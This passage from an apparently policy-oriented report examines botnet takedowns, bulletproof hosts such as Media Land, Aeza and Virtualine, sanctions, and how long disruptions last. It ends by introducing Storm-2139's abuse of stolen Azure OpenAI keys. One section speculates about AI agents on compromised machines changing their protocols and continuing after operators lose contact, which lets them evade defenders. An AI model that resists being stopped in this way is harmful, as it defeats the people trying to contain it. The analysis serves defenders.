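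Another objection is that a remote command can go wrong. When the Coreflood order came out, Chris Palmer of the Electronic Frontier Foundation called the plan "extremely sketchy", since nobody can know what a command will do on other people's computers, one of which might be running hospital equipment. The usual reply is that officials test the command first and that leaving criminals in control is more dangerous. Coreflood's stop command was cautious because a restart would undo it, but deleting the malware needs stronger evidence of safety.

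The sovereignty objection is harder to answer. Google warned in 2015 that investigators who do not know where a computer is will sometimes search one in another country. The Justice Department said that the amendment gave judges no power over computers abroad, which is true but does not help an investigator who cannot tell where a computer is. The Budapest Convention does not solve the problem either, because it lets police access stored data in another member country without asking that country only if the data is public or someone entitled to disclose it consents. The owners of infected computers have usually not been asked for consent.

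Practice has become less cautious since 2011, when the Coreflood command went only to computers in the United States. The Qakbot uninstaller also went to computers elsewhere. Eurojust's *Malware network that infected more than 700.000 victims* (2023) lists seven countries that took part, while Shadowserver's *News & Insights* reports that the criminals' database covered infections in 230 countries and territories. Emotet's uninstaller also went to computers in countries that had not taken part, though on a smaller scale.

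Officials can fairly answer that the infected computers contact the server themselves, that the change affects only criminal software, and that any machines left out could attack everyone else. Few governments are likely to complain about a free clean-up. But American officials would probably not accept the same reasoning if Chinese police deleted a program from computers in Ohio. Officials could defend the practice more easily if they told other governments beforehand, where secrecy allows, and chose redirection over deletion.

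### A protocol that stayed the same

Defenders could stop Sality because they could learn its protocol and imitate it. The reputation scores slowed them down but couldn't keep them out, because the scores followed fixed rules. CrowdStrike says the flaw in the protocol cannot be patched, and a machine that has lost all its real peers could not receive a patch from the operator anyway.

Other botnets have had better defences. Nugache, which appeared in 2006, accepted only commands signed with its operator's secret key, so a defender could join the network but could not order its machines to stop. The peer-to-peer version of Zeus automatically blocked sinkholes that contacted its machines too frequently, though a defender who knew that rule could avoid being blocked by contacting them less often.

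When operators did change their software, they had to make the changes themselves and find machines to run the new version. Researchers sinkholed the first version of Kelihos in September 2011 and the second in March 2012. A third was running by the end of 2012, and the 2017 takedown targeted the fifth. The new versions kept Kelihos alive for years, but the third was similar in design to the first two, and poisoning the peer lists still worked on the fifth.

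AI agents copied across compromised machines might be able to change their own behaviour, which would take away some of this advantage. They could detect that all their peers had disappeared within a day and try another way to find them. They could also test newcomers with questions that an imitator had not prepared for, and change the questions once defenders had learned the answers. The results of months of reverse-engineering might then be useful for only a few hours.

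The machines would still have to understand one another, so a change in the protocol must reach all of them or the network splits. Defenders can also keep an infected machine under observation and receive the change through it. They would need to respond quickly, probably with AI of their own, but they would not have to start over each time.

Isolation would also achieve less against an AI agent. A Sality machine without its operator can only continue what it was already doing, and Coreflood became easier to remove once nobody could update it. An agent with a working model and a goal could keep choosing new steps after its operator lost contact, so defenders would have to stop the program as well as cut its connections.

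That would also make the judge's task harder. In 2011, the Connecticut court in the Coreflood case approved one command with a known effect on a known program. If the program might have changed by the time the command arrived, earlier tests would be weaker evidence that the command was safe. The judge would have to approve a goal, such as stopping the agent, and let investigators choose the method, which is much more than the Coreflood court allowed.

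## Bulletproof hosts: Media Land, Aeza and Virtualine

Bulletproof hosts rent out servers that they keep online despite complaints. Most criminals need only such a server, not a peer-to-peer network like Sality's, which few of them could design. One host may serve dozens of ransomware groups, password thieves and botnets, and the operator of an AI agent could rent from it too. Putting the host out of business would hurt all of these customers, without anyone having to find them first.

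### How a bulletproof host stays online

The internet consists of tens of thousands of separately run networks, called autonomous systems. Each has its own number and announces to neighbouring networks which blocks of IP addresses it can deliver traffic to. The neighbours pass these announcements on, so routers elsewhere learn where to send traffic. A host therefore needs servers, IP addresses and at least one neighbouring network that will connect it to the rest of the internet.

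A bulletproof host also needs a safe place for its staff. Media Land and Aeza both have their headquarters in St Petersburg. Russia does not extradite its citizens, and its police rarely pursue people who attack only foreigners. According to the US Treasury's *Treasury Sanctions Global Bulletproof Hosting Service Enabling Cybercriminals and Technology Theft*, however, Russian police arrested Aeza's chief executive and its general director because the company had hosted BlackSprut, a Russian drug market. The arrests did not close Aeza, because a third owner ran it in their absence.

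Shell companies abroad can sign contracts that a Russian company might struggle to get. Britain has been a popular place to set them up. Aeza used a British branch to lease IP addresses to criminals, and another Russian host, Zservers, had a British front company called XHost Internet Solutions, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). Until 18 November 2025, directors of British companies did not have to verify their identity with the company register, so setting up a front was cheap and carried little risk.

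Bulletproof hosts can easily replace their IP addresses. The older type of address, which much of the internet still relies on, ran out years ago, and companies with spare blocks now lease them out, often through brokers. If the owner of a block ends the lease after complaints, the host can lease another.

Many bulletproof hosts do not own their servers. In November 2025 the US cybersecurity agency CISA and eight partner agencies from six countries published the guidance *Bulletproof Defense*, which explains that these hosts increasingly resell capacity they have leased or stolen from lawful hosts, data centres and cloud companies, which may not know who is using it. RedVDS rented its servers this way. If a lawful supplier ends one rental after a complaint, the reseller moves the customer to a server from a different supplier.

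If other networks start blocking the host's network number, the host can apply for a new one, which CISA says takes two to five business days. The host then announces its old addresses under the new number, possibly without moving any servers, and any filter that looks only for the old number stops working.

### MaxiDed's thin margins

In 2018 Dutch police seized the back-end servers of MaxiDed, a bulletproof host, and Noroozian and colleagues studied its databases. Their 2019 paper is still one of the few accounts of bulletproof hosting based on a host's own records rather than outside measurements.

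MaxiDed began as a server reseller and became a marketplace, where outside merchants listed servers and MaxiDed handled the customers and payments. The servers came from hundreds of lawful hosting companies, so the supply was very hard to cut off. Even a large supplier that expelled every MaxiDed merchant would have removed only a fraction of the servers on offer.

The same oversupply kept prices down. Merchants had to pay lawful hosts the normal price and could add a markup for tolerating abuse, but many others sold much the same thing. MaxiDed took in a few million dollars over about seven years and kept only a small part as profit. Noroozian and colleagues concluded that the supply chain had few effective points of intervention apart from taking down the marketplace itself, but that even a small increase in costs might make the business unsustainable.

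This finding is hopeful, but it may not apply to every host. A merchant whose costs rise cannot raise prices if competitors' costs stay the same. But if new identity checks or sanctions raise costs for all bulletproof hosts, they can all charge more. A ransomware group that earns millions from one victim can easily pay twice as much for a server. Higher prices would probably do more to discourage spammers and small-time fraudsters.

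### Media Land and what sanctions forbid

Media Land has lasted much longer than most of its competitors. In CyberScoop's *Five Eyes just made life harder for bulletproof hosting providers*, an analyst at the security company Recorded Future said attackers had used its infrastructure since at least 2015. Its owner, Alexander Volosovik, advertised on criminal forums as "Yalishanda". Kirill Zatolokin allegedly collected payments and dealt with customers, and Yulia Pankova managed the money, according to The Record's *US, allies sanction Russian bulletproof hosting services for ransomware support*. Media Land's customers included the ransomware groups LockBit, BlackSuit and Play. The National Crime Agency's *Prolific bulletproof hosting service sanctioned by the UK and allies* adds Evil Corp and Black Basta.

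On 19 November 2025 the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Media Land, its sister company ML.Cloud and the people behind them. Australia joined them in sanctioning the two companies and two of the people. A government department can impose sanctions without a judge's prior approval, and unlike a restraining order, they do not expire after two weeks.

An American sanctions listing restricts how other people can deal with the listed company. The US Treasury sets out the rules in its announcement about Aeza, and the same rules apply to Media Land. Anyone in the United States who holds the company's property must freeze and report it. Americans may not provide the company with money, goods or services, or accept any from it, without a government licence or an exemption. The ban also covers any business in which listed people or companies together own at least 50%. Civil liability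 is strict, so the Treasury can fine a company that broke the rules unknowingly.

American banks have to freeze any account they find belonging to a sanctioned host and refuse payments. American data centres have to stop renting it space, even if it pays its bills, and American networks have to stop selling it a connection. Foreign banks usually freeze accounts and refuse payments too, because they need access to dollars and could face penalties of their own. Media Land's entry in OFAC's *Sanctions List Search*, the Treasury's public database, carries a warning of "secondary sanctions risk", meaning that a foreigner who deals with the company may be put on a sanctions list too.

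Australia makes it a crime, punishable by up to ten years in prison, to provide assets to the listed companies or people or to deal with their assets, according to the Australian Foreign Minister's *Sanctions imposed on Russian cybercrime service providers for malicious cyber activity* (2025). British sanctions freeze assets and forbid making money or "economic resources" available to those listed. The American ban expressly covers services, but it is less clear that a British network breaks British law merely by carrying a listed company's traffic.

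That uncertainty matters because Media Land had two main connections to the internet. Zach Edwards of the security company Silent Push told CyberScoop that these were a Russian network and a British one, RETN Limited, and that Media Land would stay online until they cut it off. Even if RETN had cut it off the same day, the Russian network had no legal reason to do the same.

Sanctions also leave the servers running. They do not affect an account at a Russian bank that does no business abroad, or a cryptocurrency payment that never passes through an exchange that checks sanctions lists. The hosts' customers keep their stolen data and access to victims' computers. Sanctioned people will have trouble travelling to Australia, but they can go on living in St Petersburg.

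American sanctions closed the volunteer collective Autistici/Inventati within eleven days. Eight months after sanctioning Media Land, the United States still considered it important enough to offer a reward for information about it. Media Land had spent ten years preparing to operate without the American registries and ordinary payment companies that the collective relied on. Sanctions work best against organisations that want to obey the law, so they are rather poorly suited to bulletproof hosts.

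Sanctions work better when more countries join. The EU sanctioned Media Land on 13 July 2026, according to the US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals Indicted for International Cybercrimes*. This may have mattered more than Australia's sanctions, because the RIPE NCC, the registry that allocates IP addresses and network numbers in Europe and Russia, is in Amsterdam and must obey EU sanctions. When the EU sanctions a RIPE NCC member, the registry freezes the member's registrations, so the member cannot get new addresses or transfer the ones it has. But the member keeps its existing addresses and can still lease other people's under another name.

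The day after the EU acted, the United States unsealed an indictment against Volosovik, Zatolokin, Pankova and the two companies. A grand jury had returned it in December 2024, and it stayed secret for 19 months, perhaps because prosecutors hoped one of the three would travel abroad. The US Department of Justice's *Three Russian Nationals and Two Companies Indicted for International Cybercrimes* lists 42 victims in 21 states and puts the losses at more than $62 million. Prosecutors also allege that Media Land had infrastructure in China, Finland, the Netherlands and the United States. Police in Finland and the Netherlands can seize equipment there, which puts a Russian host that uses it partly within reach. But the investigation took seven years, and the Justice Department announced no arrests at the end of it.

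### Aeza's new network

Aeza shows how quickly a sanctioned host can reorganize. Its customers included the people behind Lumma, the password-stealing program whose domains Microsoft seized in May 2025. The US Treasury sanctioned Aeza on 1 July 2025, along with its British branch, two Russian subsidiaries and four managers.

On 10 July the British company Hypercore received a new network number. On 20 July Silent Push detected blocks of Aeza's addresses moving to Hypercore's network. The network soon had more than 2,100 addresses, which was unusually fast growth for a new network. Silent Push could not tell whether Aeza had renamed itself or handed its business to a close partner. Either way, little changed for customers, who could keep their servers and addresses.

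On 19 November, the United States and Britain imposed sanctions on Hypercore, which they called a front for Aeza, and on Aeza's new director, Maksim Makarov. The United States also sanctioned a Serbian and an Uzbek company that had supplied Aeza with technical infrastructure. Cyprus Mail's *US, UK and Australia sanction Russian cyber firms over ransomware links* (2025) reports that Britain added Aeza itself to its Russia sanctions list at the same time. Aeza had by then been under American but not British sanctions for more than four months, and had used Hypercore, a British company, to evade the American ones.

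It is hard to blame the delay on a lack of evidence. Networks have to announce their addresses publicly to receive traffic, so anyone watching could see the move on the day it happened, but proving who controls a front company takes longer. The American 50% rule would have covered Hypercore automatically if Aeza had openly owned it, so Aeza had good reason not to. When a listed host moves address blocks to a new network, sanctions officials could use a procedure like that of Microsoft's court monitors and give the new network a quick way to object.

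Sanctioning a host can still have a useful delayed effect on people who help it. In 2025 the EU sanctioned Stark Industries Solutions, a host that Russia's intelligence agencies had often used. Two related hosting companies in the Netherlands took control of its infrastructure. According to KrebsOnSecurity's *Netherlands Seizes 800 Servers, Arrests 2 for Aiding Cyberattacks* (2026), Dutch authorities arrested the companies' co-owners in May 2026. Running a front from Amsterdam is much riskier than running one on paper from St Petersburg. However, the arrests came about a year after the sanctions, and neither man had been convicted.

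Sanctions seem to do more when police seize equipment at the same time. The United States, Britain and Australia sanctioned Zservers in February 2025, and Dutch police seized 127 of its servers the same week, before its customers had time to act on the news. When the Treasury sanctioned Aeza, it announced no seizure of servers, and the host had almost three weeks to move.

### Virtualine and the seized domain

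Virtualine advertised that it would not help the police. In September 2024 it told a user of a criminal forum that its servers were suitable for "all illegal/black hat activities" except child abuse material and terrorism. In June 2025 it boasted that it had "ignored more abuse than your last three therapists". The company also traded as Secury, Massgod, Spamhouse, Lanedo and Omegatech.

The exception for child abuse material was false. The US Department of Justice's *“Bulletproof” website domain seized in international law enforcement operation* (2026) describes a forum whose users sold sexual images of children and adults and could hire hackers to steal more from victims' accounts. Virtualine gave the forum an IP address in about December 2025. From January 2026, Virtualine received notices from police in Germany, Canada and Australia, the US National Center for Missing and Exploited Children,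 and a victim's lawyer. It kept the forum online and helped it build a new site for uploading and selling the images.

In March 2026 Virtualine began to advertise an "additional protection plan". If the police sent an official request about a customer's server, Virtualine would move the customer to a shell company with no visible connection to Virtualine and switch the server back on. Aeza had used the same method for itself. Under the plan, a police request would also serve as a warning, which is a good argument for seizing such a server without sending one.

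On 27 October 2026 the FBI seized virtualine.net under a court order. The FBI's partners were police in Germany, the Netherlands and Britain, the network company Lumen, and OverRIPE, a group of independent researchers, according to *FBI seizes Virtualine, bulletproof hosting provider that promised to shield criminals* (Markovic, 2026). An American court could order the seizure because Verisign, an American company, runs the .net and .com registries.

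Customers used virtualine.net to find the company, order servers and pay for them. Losing it must have been inconvenient, especially for new customers, but existing customers can still reach their servers through an IP address or another domain name. Kapko (2026), in *Officials seize domain of top bulletproof hosting provider Virtualine*, reports that TRM Labs, which traces cryptocurrency payments, warned that the seizure did not prove that the operator had stopped working or that customers had lost their servers. The Justice Department supported this point in its announcement, which reported that Virtualine was still hosting the forum's new site that day. Prosecutors did not name the people behind Virtualine or announce any charges.

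Virtualine's payment records may be more useful to investigators than its domain name, because investigators can use the payments to find customers through the exchanges where they bought or sold bitcoin. The company offered a payment option called "BTC [NO-AML]", which promised customers that nobody would flag their bitcoin as criminal money. But bitcoin payments are public, and TRM Labs could follow many of them. TRM found that Virtualine had received almost a fifth of the criminal money that went to the bulletproof hosts it tracked in 2026. A Russian drug market accounted for nearly 44% of the direct payments that TRM could attribute, a sextortion scheme for nearly 17% and ransomware for nearly 5%. Virtualine's paying customers also included the operation behind StealC, one of the two programs in Microsoft's Florida lawsuit.

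Dutch police took about 50 servers from a data centre in Limburg on the day of the domain seizure. They said the servers belonged to a bulletproof host, which they did not name, and that they now had information on more than 3,000 of its customers. Gore-Langton (2026), in *Police seize dozens of servers in Limburg over cybercrime*, reported that nobody had confirmed a connection with Virtualine, but there probably was one. Blik op nieuws' *Internationale politieactie tegen bulletproof hoster* attributes the server seizure to the cybercrime team of the Midden-Nederland police. The same force helped the FBI with Virtualine, and the FBI and German police took part in both investigations.

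If the servers were Virtualine's, the operation did far more damage than the domain seizure alone. Police kept the data centre's location secret because it also housed lawful companies' servers. They evidently removed the host's machines and left the others running, which is easier when seizing physical servers than when blocking a network.

Other hosts may take over the customers. The security company Intel 471 reported in August 2026 that earlier crackdowns had pushed customers towards newer hosts run by former resellers, according to Martin (2026), in *FBI seizes ‘bulletproof’ hosting site accused of facilitating child abuse, money laundering*. This fits the MaxiDed records, since a merchant who already rents from lawful hosts needs only a new website and some forum posts to start a business. Many small hosts are harder to monitor than a few large ones, but they may also be less reliable,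 and customers have less reason to trust them.

### Hosts within reach

In 2008, McColo, a hosting company in San Jose, California, ran control servers for several of the largest spam botnets. Brian Krebs, then a reporter at the *Washington Post*, sent evidence to Global Crossing and Hurricane Electric, the two companies that supplied most of McColo's internet connection. Both cut it off on 11 November, and spam worldwide fell sharply that day.

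Neither company needed a court order, because both could end the service under their contracts. Four days later McColo got back online for several hours through a different supplier, TeliaSonera. The operators of one botnet, Rustock, used the time to move its controls to servers in Russia before TeliaSonera cut the connection. Anyone who disconnects a host should therefore first warn every other network that might take it on as a customer.

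The McColo method was fast and cheap, but it depended on American suppliers that cared about their reputation, so it would not have worked on a host with a Russian supplier. It also produced no arrests, and because nobody seized the servers when McColo was disconnected, police had no copy of the evidence on them. Two companies made the decision based on a journalist's research and their own judgement. They were right about McColo, but a wrongly accused host would have had no hearing.

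German police, by contrast, raided the bulletproof host CyberBunker. Its Dutch founder, Herman Johan Xennt, ran a data centre in a former military bunker in the German town of Traben-Trarbach. CyberBunker's customers included Wall Street Market, then one of the world's largest online drug markets. In September 2019, after an investigation of about five years, several hundred officers entered the bunker and seized the servers, having arranged for the staff to be at a restaurant at the time. Physical defences such as the bunker's five metres of concrete give a host little protection if the country it operates from is willing to send police.

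In December 2021 a court in Trier convicted Xennt and seven others of belonging to a criminal organisation and sentenced Xennt to five years and nine months in prison. But it acquitted them of aiding their customers' crimes, which prosecutors put at about 249,000, because it was not satisfied that they had known enough about the individual crimes. Germany's highest criminal court upheld the convictions in 2023.

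The acquittal shows why complaints matter even when a host ignores them. EU law generally protects a host from liability for its customers' illegal material if the host does not know about the material or removes it promptly after finding out. A host that has received a specific notice can no longer claim that it did not know. Police in three countries notified Virtualine about one forum, and Virtualine then helped the forum expand. If its operators are ever brought to court, prosecutors will find it much easier to prove knowledge than they did with CyberBunker.

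### Blocking a whole network

If nobody can raid the host or persuade its suppliers to act, other networks can still refuse its traffic. The simplest way is to block all traffic from the host's network number. This is unfair when some of the customers aren't criminals, which is often the case.

CISA warns that bulletproof hosts often spread their servers over several networks so that they make up only a small part of each. If a host rented 200 of the 50,000 addresses in an ordinary data-centre company's network, blocking the whole network would cut off 49,800 other addresses, and the host could move its 200 within days. In such cases CISA advises internet providers and companies to consider blocking smaller ranges or individual addresses, and to weigh the likely harm to lawful traffic each time.

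Targeting individual IP addresses can also be risky, because many websites may share one. In August 2022, Austrian internet providers carried out a copyright order by blocking 11 Cloudflare addresses, which made large numbers of unrelated websites unreachable.

Hypercore's network, by contrast, was new and small, and the address blocks that moved into it had come from a host under sanctions. Blocking the whole network would have affected mostly Aeza's customers. Some of them were probably lawful, because Aeza openly sold cheap servers to anyone. They would have had good reason to complain if their websites had gone offline without warning, but less reason if they had been warned and had stayed.

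Blocking a whole network therefore seems justified if the host itself controls the network and has ignored repeated, specific notices about serious crimes, and if its lawful customers are few or have been warned. It is not justified against an ordinary data-centre company that has unknowingly rented space to a bad reseller, because the company will usually remove the reseller once told, and cutting off its other customers gains nothing.

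How strict a block should be also depends on who applies it. A hospital that blocks a network on its own equipment can reasonably be strict because it affects only its staff and patients, whereas an internet provider decides for all its customers. CISA suggests that providers tell customers what they block and consider letting them opt out. Providers can also offer stricter filters to customers who want them.

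Blocks have to expire because an address range used by a bulletproof host may later belong to a school. CISA proposes that providers agree on a fixed period, such as 90 days, for blocking a network's malicious address ranges. They would then ask the network's operator to confirm that the abusive customers are gone, and block the ranges again if nothing has changed. This gives a careless network a reason to clean up, but it will not deter a bulletproof host, which can change network numbers about 20 times in the same period if it applies for a new one every few days.

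CISA hopes such blocks will push criminals towards lawful hosts that answer complaints. Many bulletproof hosts already resell space from those hosts, so the policy works only if lawful hosts check their customers. CISA recommends verifying identity documents and company details and asking for a one-cent payment from a bank account. It also recommends making new customers send a code from the contact address they gave, because some use addresses that can only receive messages. Fox Tempest got past Microsoft's checks with forged documents, so determined criminals will get past these too. But each forged identity costs money and takes time, and MaxiDed's merchants had little of either to spare.

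The guidance is weakest on correcting mistaken blocks. CISA recommends that every network record why it imposed a block and respond quickly to people who object. The advice is voluntary, and a network does not have to lift its block because another has. A small business on a blocked address range may have to find out which networks are blocking it and persuade each one to stop.

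## How long takedowns last

Most takedowns reduce crime for weeks or months, and few end it for good. The evidence comes from spam filters, decoy servers, antivirus software and the criminals' own statistics. Each source covers only part of the activity, so estimates for the same takedown can differ widely.

### Spam after McColo

When McColo's suppliers disconnected it in November 2008, six large botnets lost their control servers and spam fell at once. Clayton (2009), in *How much did shutting down McColo help?*, examined seven weeks of email at a British internet provider with about 150,000 customers. Legitimate email stayed roughly constant, while spam dropped and varied less from day to day. A filter that rejected messages to nonexistent addresses had blocked as many as 900,000 a day before the disconnection and blocked about 50,000 a day afterwards.

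Estimates of the worldwide fall in spam ranged from 5% to 90%. Spamhaus saw attempts to deliver spam fall by about 60%, and suspected that the lower estimates came from companies that counted only messages that got past blocklists. The blocklists already stopped much of the botnets' spam, so people protected by them noticed less of a change. Clayton's figures support this explanation, because the number of messages that blocklists rejected fell by more than spam as a whole.

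Spam began to rise again after two weeks. Virus Bulletin's *Spam levels recover* (2009) cites Google's seven-day averages, which were back at the old level in the second half of March, four months after the disconnection. *Analyzing the aftermath of the McColo shutdown* (2009), which used a security company's data on spam sources, also found a full recovery, although 87% of the regions that sent spam had seen some reduction. If spam fell by 60% and then recovered steadily over four months, the disconnection prevented about five weeks' worth of it, which was an excellent result for such a cheap measure.

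### Botnets with a backup

One of McColo's botnets escaped because the host got back online for a few hours. *Beheading Hydras* (Nadji, Antonakakis and colleagues, 2013) describes most companies' takedown methods as ad hoc. According to The Register (2013), the paper analysed 45 active botnets and found that some takedowns worked and others had no significant long-term effect. Botnets with a second control channel, which do not need their host to come back online, were far more resilient. That November, Lemos (2013) listed Kelihos, Citadel and Zeus as botnets that had each recovered after a takedown seemed to work (*Botnets Keep Springing Back to Life After Takedowns, Damballa CTO Says*).

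An incomplete takedown can look complete at first because infected machines may show no activity until they try their backup control channel. A count of active machines from the first week is therefore weak evidence of success.

### Attacks for hire

A booter is a website that sells distributed denial-of-service (DDoS) attacks, which flood a target with traffic from many machines. Subscriptions start at a few dollars a month. Many customers are teenagers who want to knock an opponent out of an online game or disrupt a school exam.

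On 14 December 2022 the FBI seized 49 domains belonging to 48 of the largest booters, about half of those then operating. A second wave on 5 May 2023 took 13 more domains. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025) studied both waves in *Assessing the Aftermath*, probably the most thorough measurement of any takedown. Some of them had helped the police prepare the operation, but their findings are unfavorable to it.

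Of the 48 booters in the first wave, 25 came back, half of them within 19 hours. All 11 booters in the second wave came back, after a median of 42 hours. Nine of those had already lost a domain in December, and their operators had become quicker at replacing one, typically getting the site running within an hour of buying a new domain.

Customers were slower to return. Visits to the replacement sites after the first wave were 80–90% below what the original sites had received. To see whether attacks had fallen as far, Vu and colleagues checked four sources of attack counts. Two are networks of decoy servers, which imitate the misconfigured machines that booters use to amplify traffic. The third is NETSCOUT, a company that helps networks resist DDoS attacks, and the fourth is the running totals that booters publish to attract customers. The table shows approximate weekly attacks around the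 first wave.

| Source | Attacks counted | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hopscotch decoys | Amplified attacks | 45,000 | 25,000 |
| AmpPot decoys | Amplified attacks | 80,000 | 40,000 |
| NETSCOUT | Attacks using UDP, the type of traffic booters favour | 100,000 | 70,000 |
| Booters' own totals | All attacks sold | 55 million | 45 million |

These falls range from 18% to 50%, and Vu and colleagues put the overall effect at 20–40%. Attacks recovered within about six weeks. Even if the full reduction had lasted six weeks, it would have prevented about 1 to 2.5 weeks' worth of attacks. The second wave had no clear effect in any of the four sources.

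The first wave's effect may also have been smaller than it looks. Vu and colleagues used a statistical model to allow for trends and seasons, but the seizures came just before Christmas, when attacks often decline anyway. Two of the four sources also show a significant drop at Christmas 2021, when there was no takedown. The researchers therefore treat their estimate as an upper bound.

New, smaller booters accounted for the recovery. The two largest services, which reported more than half of all attacks, survived both waves. Police left one booter to its local authorities because its domains and hosting were outside the United States.

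### Lumma after May 2025

Four security companies tracked Lumma, the password-stealing program, after the seizures of May 2025. Trend Micro's *Back to Business* reports that the number of customer accounts Lumma targeted dipped slightly in May and returned to its usual level in June and July. The takedown had missed an important part of the operation. Lumma's main developer wrote on a criminal forum that police could not confiscate his server because of where it was, so they broke into it remotely and twice wiped its disks, including the backups. Nobody else has confirmed this, but the quick recovery suggests that he still had what he needed to restart.

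ESET (2025), which helped with the takedown, reports a much larger fall on the computers that run its antivirus software. It counted fewer than 9,000 attempted Lumma attacks between June and November 2025, down 86% from more than 60,000 in the previous six months. But ESET also says that detections soon returned to levels similar to those before the takedown. The two statements are hard to reconcile, because the earlier total averages more than 10,000 attacks a month, which is more than ESET counted in the whole second period. Lumma may already have been unusually quiet just before the takedown.

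Lumma's worst month was probably September, although no police force claimed an operation against it that month. On 17 September someone announced on a forum that the operators' Telegram accounts had been stolen. A website called Lumma Rats had already begun publishing names, home addresses and bank details attributed to the operators, which nobody has verified. ESET saw the number of control domains collapse on the 17th and return to its earlier level by 7 October. Trend Micro recorded a sharp decline in activity as Lumma's customers moved to two rivals, Vidar and StealC.

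Lumma recovered from this as well, but with weaker infrastructure. Trend Micro's *Increase in Lumma Stealer Activity Coincides with Use of Adaptive Browser Fingerprinting* describes a rise in activity from the week of 20 October. New copies of the malware listed only one working control server. The other domains they listed were outdated, and Microsoft had already sinkholed some of them. Before the takedown, the operators had changed their domains regularly. Bitdefender's *LummaStealer Is Getting a Second Life Alongside CastleLoader* reports another surge less than a year after the takedown.

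### What happened to Endgame's targets

The evidence on Operation Endgame is thinner. Recorded Future's *2025 Year in Review* (2026) counts control servers rather than attacks on customers. Rhadamanthys, which Endgame struck in November 2025, grew from about 5% of the control servers for password-stealing malware that the company detected in 2024 to around 30% in 2025. The number of Rhadamanthys servers then fell sharply towards the end of the year. But the data stop about seven weeks after the strike, only a week longer than the booters took to recover.

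DanaBot, targeted in May 2025, reappeared in the second half of that year with 10 to 30 active servers at a time. Recorded Future found high turnover among loaders, the programs that get into a computer and install other malware, after Endgame's first strike in 2024. An existing family called Latrodectus expanded, and newer ones such as CastleLoader became prominent. CastleLoader later helped spread Lumma, so the gap left by the 2024 takedown may have helped another target recover.

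### Why some effects last longer

How long a takedown lasts depends partly on how much of the operation the authorities disrupt. Emotet stayed offline for more than nine months and had to find new victims, while Lumma kept its software and developer and mainly needed new domains. Booters can replace a domain even more easily because regular customers can find the new address on Telegram.

Arrests should help, but this is hard to show from the available measurements. American authorities charged six people and British police arrested one around the first wave of booter takedowns, and 23 of the 48 booters never returned. Some of their operators may have quit because they feared arrest, and others because the business was too small to be worth rebuilding. Recorded Future found that Meduza, another password stealer, fell from over 40% of the control panels for such malware in 2024 to about 5%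 in 2025. It suggested a link with the arrest of three suspected Meduza developers in Russia, but those arrests came in late October, too late to account for most of a year's decline.

Customers who have a substitute can continue almost immediately. About a quarter of the IP addresses that visited a seized booter site visited at least one other, so many customers already knew of an alternative. Recorded Future (2025) found that several Lumma customers used Vidar, StealC or Meduza at the same time, partly to limit the damage if police disrupted one. Removing a single supplier from such a market mostly affects that supplier. An arrest can have the same weakness, because it leaves the remaining sellers with one fewer competitor.

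Losing customers' trust may do a criminal service more lasting harm than losing equipment. Lumma replaced its domains within three weeks of the September leak, but customers had reason to worry that the people they paid could not protect their own accounts. Britain's National Crime Agency tried to create similar doubt. Before the first wave, it set up fake booters, let people register, and then showed them a warning. The sites drew about 7,000 visits in two months, but interest mostly faded within about a week. The agency's earlier search advertisements, which warned people in Britain that such attacks were illegal, worked for longer. They cost a few thousand pounds, and attacks on British targets stayed flat for six months while attacks elsewhere rose. The effect disappeared soon after the advertisements stopped.

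### What the counts leave out

Seizing more domains does not necessarily make the effect last longer. The December 2022 wave seized more than three times as many booter domains as a similar operation in December 2018, but attacks recovered in about six weeks both times.

A takedown can raise server counts, because operators who keep losing servers have to set up more of them. An operation under heavy pressure could therefore look larger than one left alone. Lumma accounted for more than 35% of the password-stealing servers that Recorded Future detected in 2025, the largest share of any malware family, though that figure includes more than four months before the takedown. Recorded Future also adds new detection methods each year, which makes comparisons between years unreliable.

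Antivirus companies come closer to measuring harm, but they see only their own customers, who may live in different countries from most victims. During a single email campaign, 70% of ESET's Lumma detections in one day were in Mexico. A burst like that can greatly change a company's totals even if infections worldwide change little.

The Lumma figures don't measure whether fewer people had their passwords stolen. Lumma often reached victims through ClickFix, a trick in which a fake error message or security check persuades someone to run a harmful command. ESET's detections of the fake security checks fell from more than 1.6 million to under 60,000 after the takedown. But ESET (2026) found that ClickFix detections more than doubled in the following half-year, so criminals were still using the method, whichever malware it delivered. The booter study is more informative because it counts attacks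 from any service, including services that opened after the seizures.

### Whether repeated disruption is worth it

Vu and colleagues argue that repeated disruption is worthwhile even without arrests, because it makes a criminal service less reliable, harder to advertise and more tiring to run. About half of the booters in the first wave never came back, and one operator wrote the next day that his income was "risky and unsustainable". On Hack Forums, a large forum for amateur hackers, the belief that booters are legal was much less common than five years earlier. Light Blue Touchpaper's *Taking Down Booters* (2025), a summary of the study, says it would be a win if booters became a niche service for committed criminals instead of a casual purchase for teenagers. APNIC's *Global DDoS-for-hire takedown* (2023) describes the relief as temporary and the impact as smaller than hoped, but predicts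 some deterrence.

The less hopeful reading is that takedowns remove the weakest operators and teach the rest to evade them. In the second wave every booter returned, and the share of seized domains with an American registrar had fallen from 88% to 69%. The numbers are small, but Lumma also moved away from American companies. Before May 2025 it usually hid its servers behind Cloudflare, an American company that courts can order to act. Afterwards it shifted to Russian data centres and bulletproof hosts, including Aeza and Virtualine. Each takedown may therefore leave less infrastructure within reach of the next court order.

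That move also makes Lumma's traffic easier to block. A company can block a bulletproof host's network, but it cannot easily block Cloudflare, because a large part of the ordinary web depends on it. Whether the move makes Lumma's operators safer depends on how many potential victims block the host's network.

Takedowns seem to work on casual customers and half-hearted operators, but much less on operators who depend on the income. They are easiest to justify when they are cheap, or when even a few quiet weeks matter, such as during school exams. The evidence for a lasting reduction is weak. Keeping attacks down all year would take a successful takedown roughly every six weeks, but the two waves of booter takedowns came almost five months apart and the second achieved little. The campaign has nevertheless continued, and another 53 domains were seized in April 2026 (The Hacker News, 2026).

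## Lawsuits against people abroad who misuse AI: Storm-2139, Outsider Enterprise and EvilTokens

Since December 2024, Microsoft and Google have used the civil procedure from the botnet cases against people who misuse AI. The groups they sued used AI models to make forbidden images, run text-message scams and plan fraud. As far as anyone has disclosed, no group left an AI agent to operate alone. But the groups relied on other companies' models and servers, as many foreign operators of AI agents would.

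### Storm-2139 and the stolen keys

Microsoft sells access to OpenAI's models through its cloud service Azure OpenAI. A customer's program usually identifies itself with an API key, a string of 52 random letters and numbers sent with every request. Anyone who copies the key can send requests at the customer's expense. In late July 2024, Microsoft found that someone was using customers' keys to make images that Microsoft's rules forbid, including sexual images of celebrities. Microsoft's *Disrupting a global cybercrime network abusing generative AI* says the group behind this, which the company calls Storm-2139, collected credentials exposed in public sources and resold the access.

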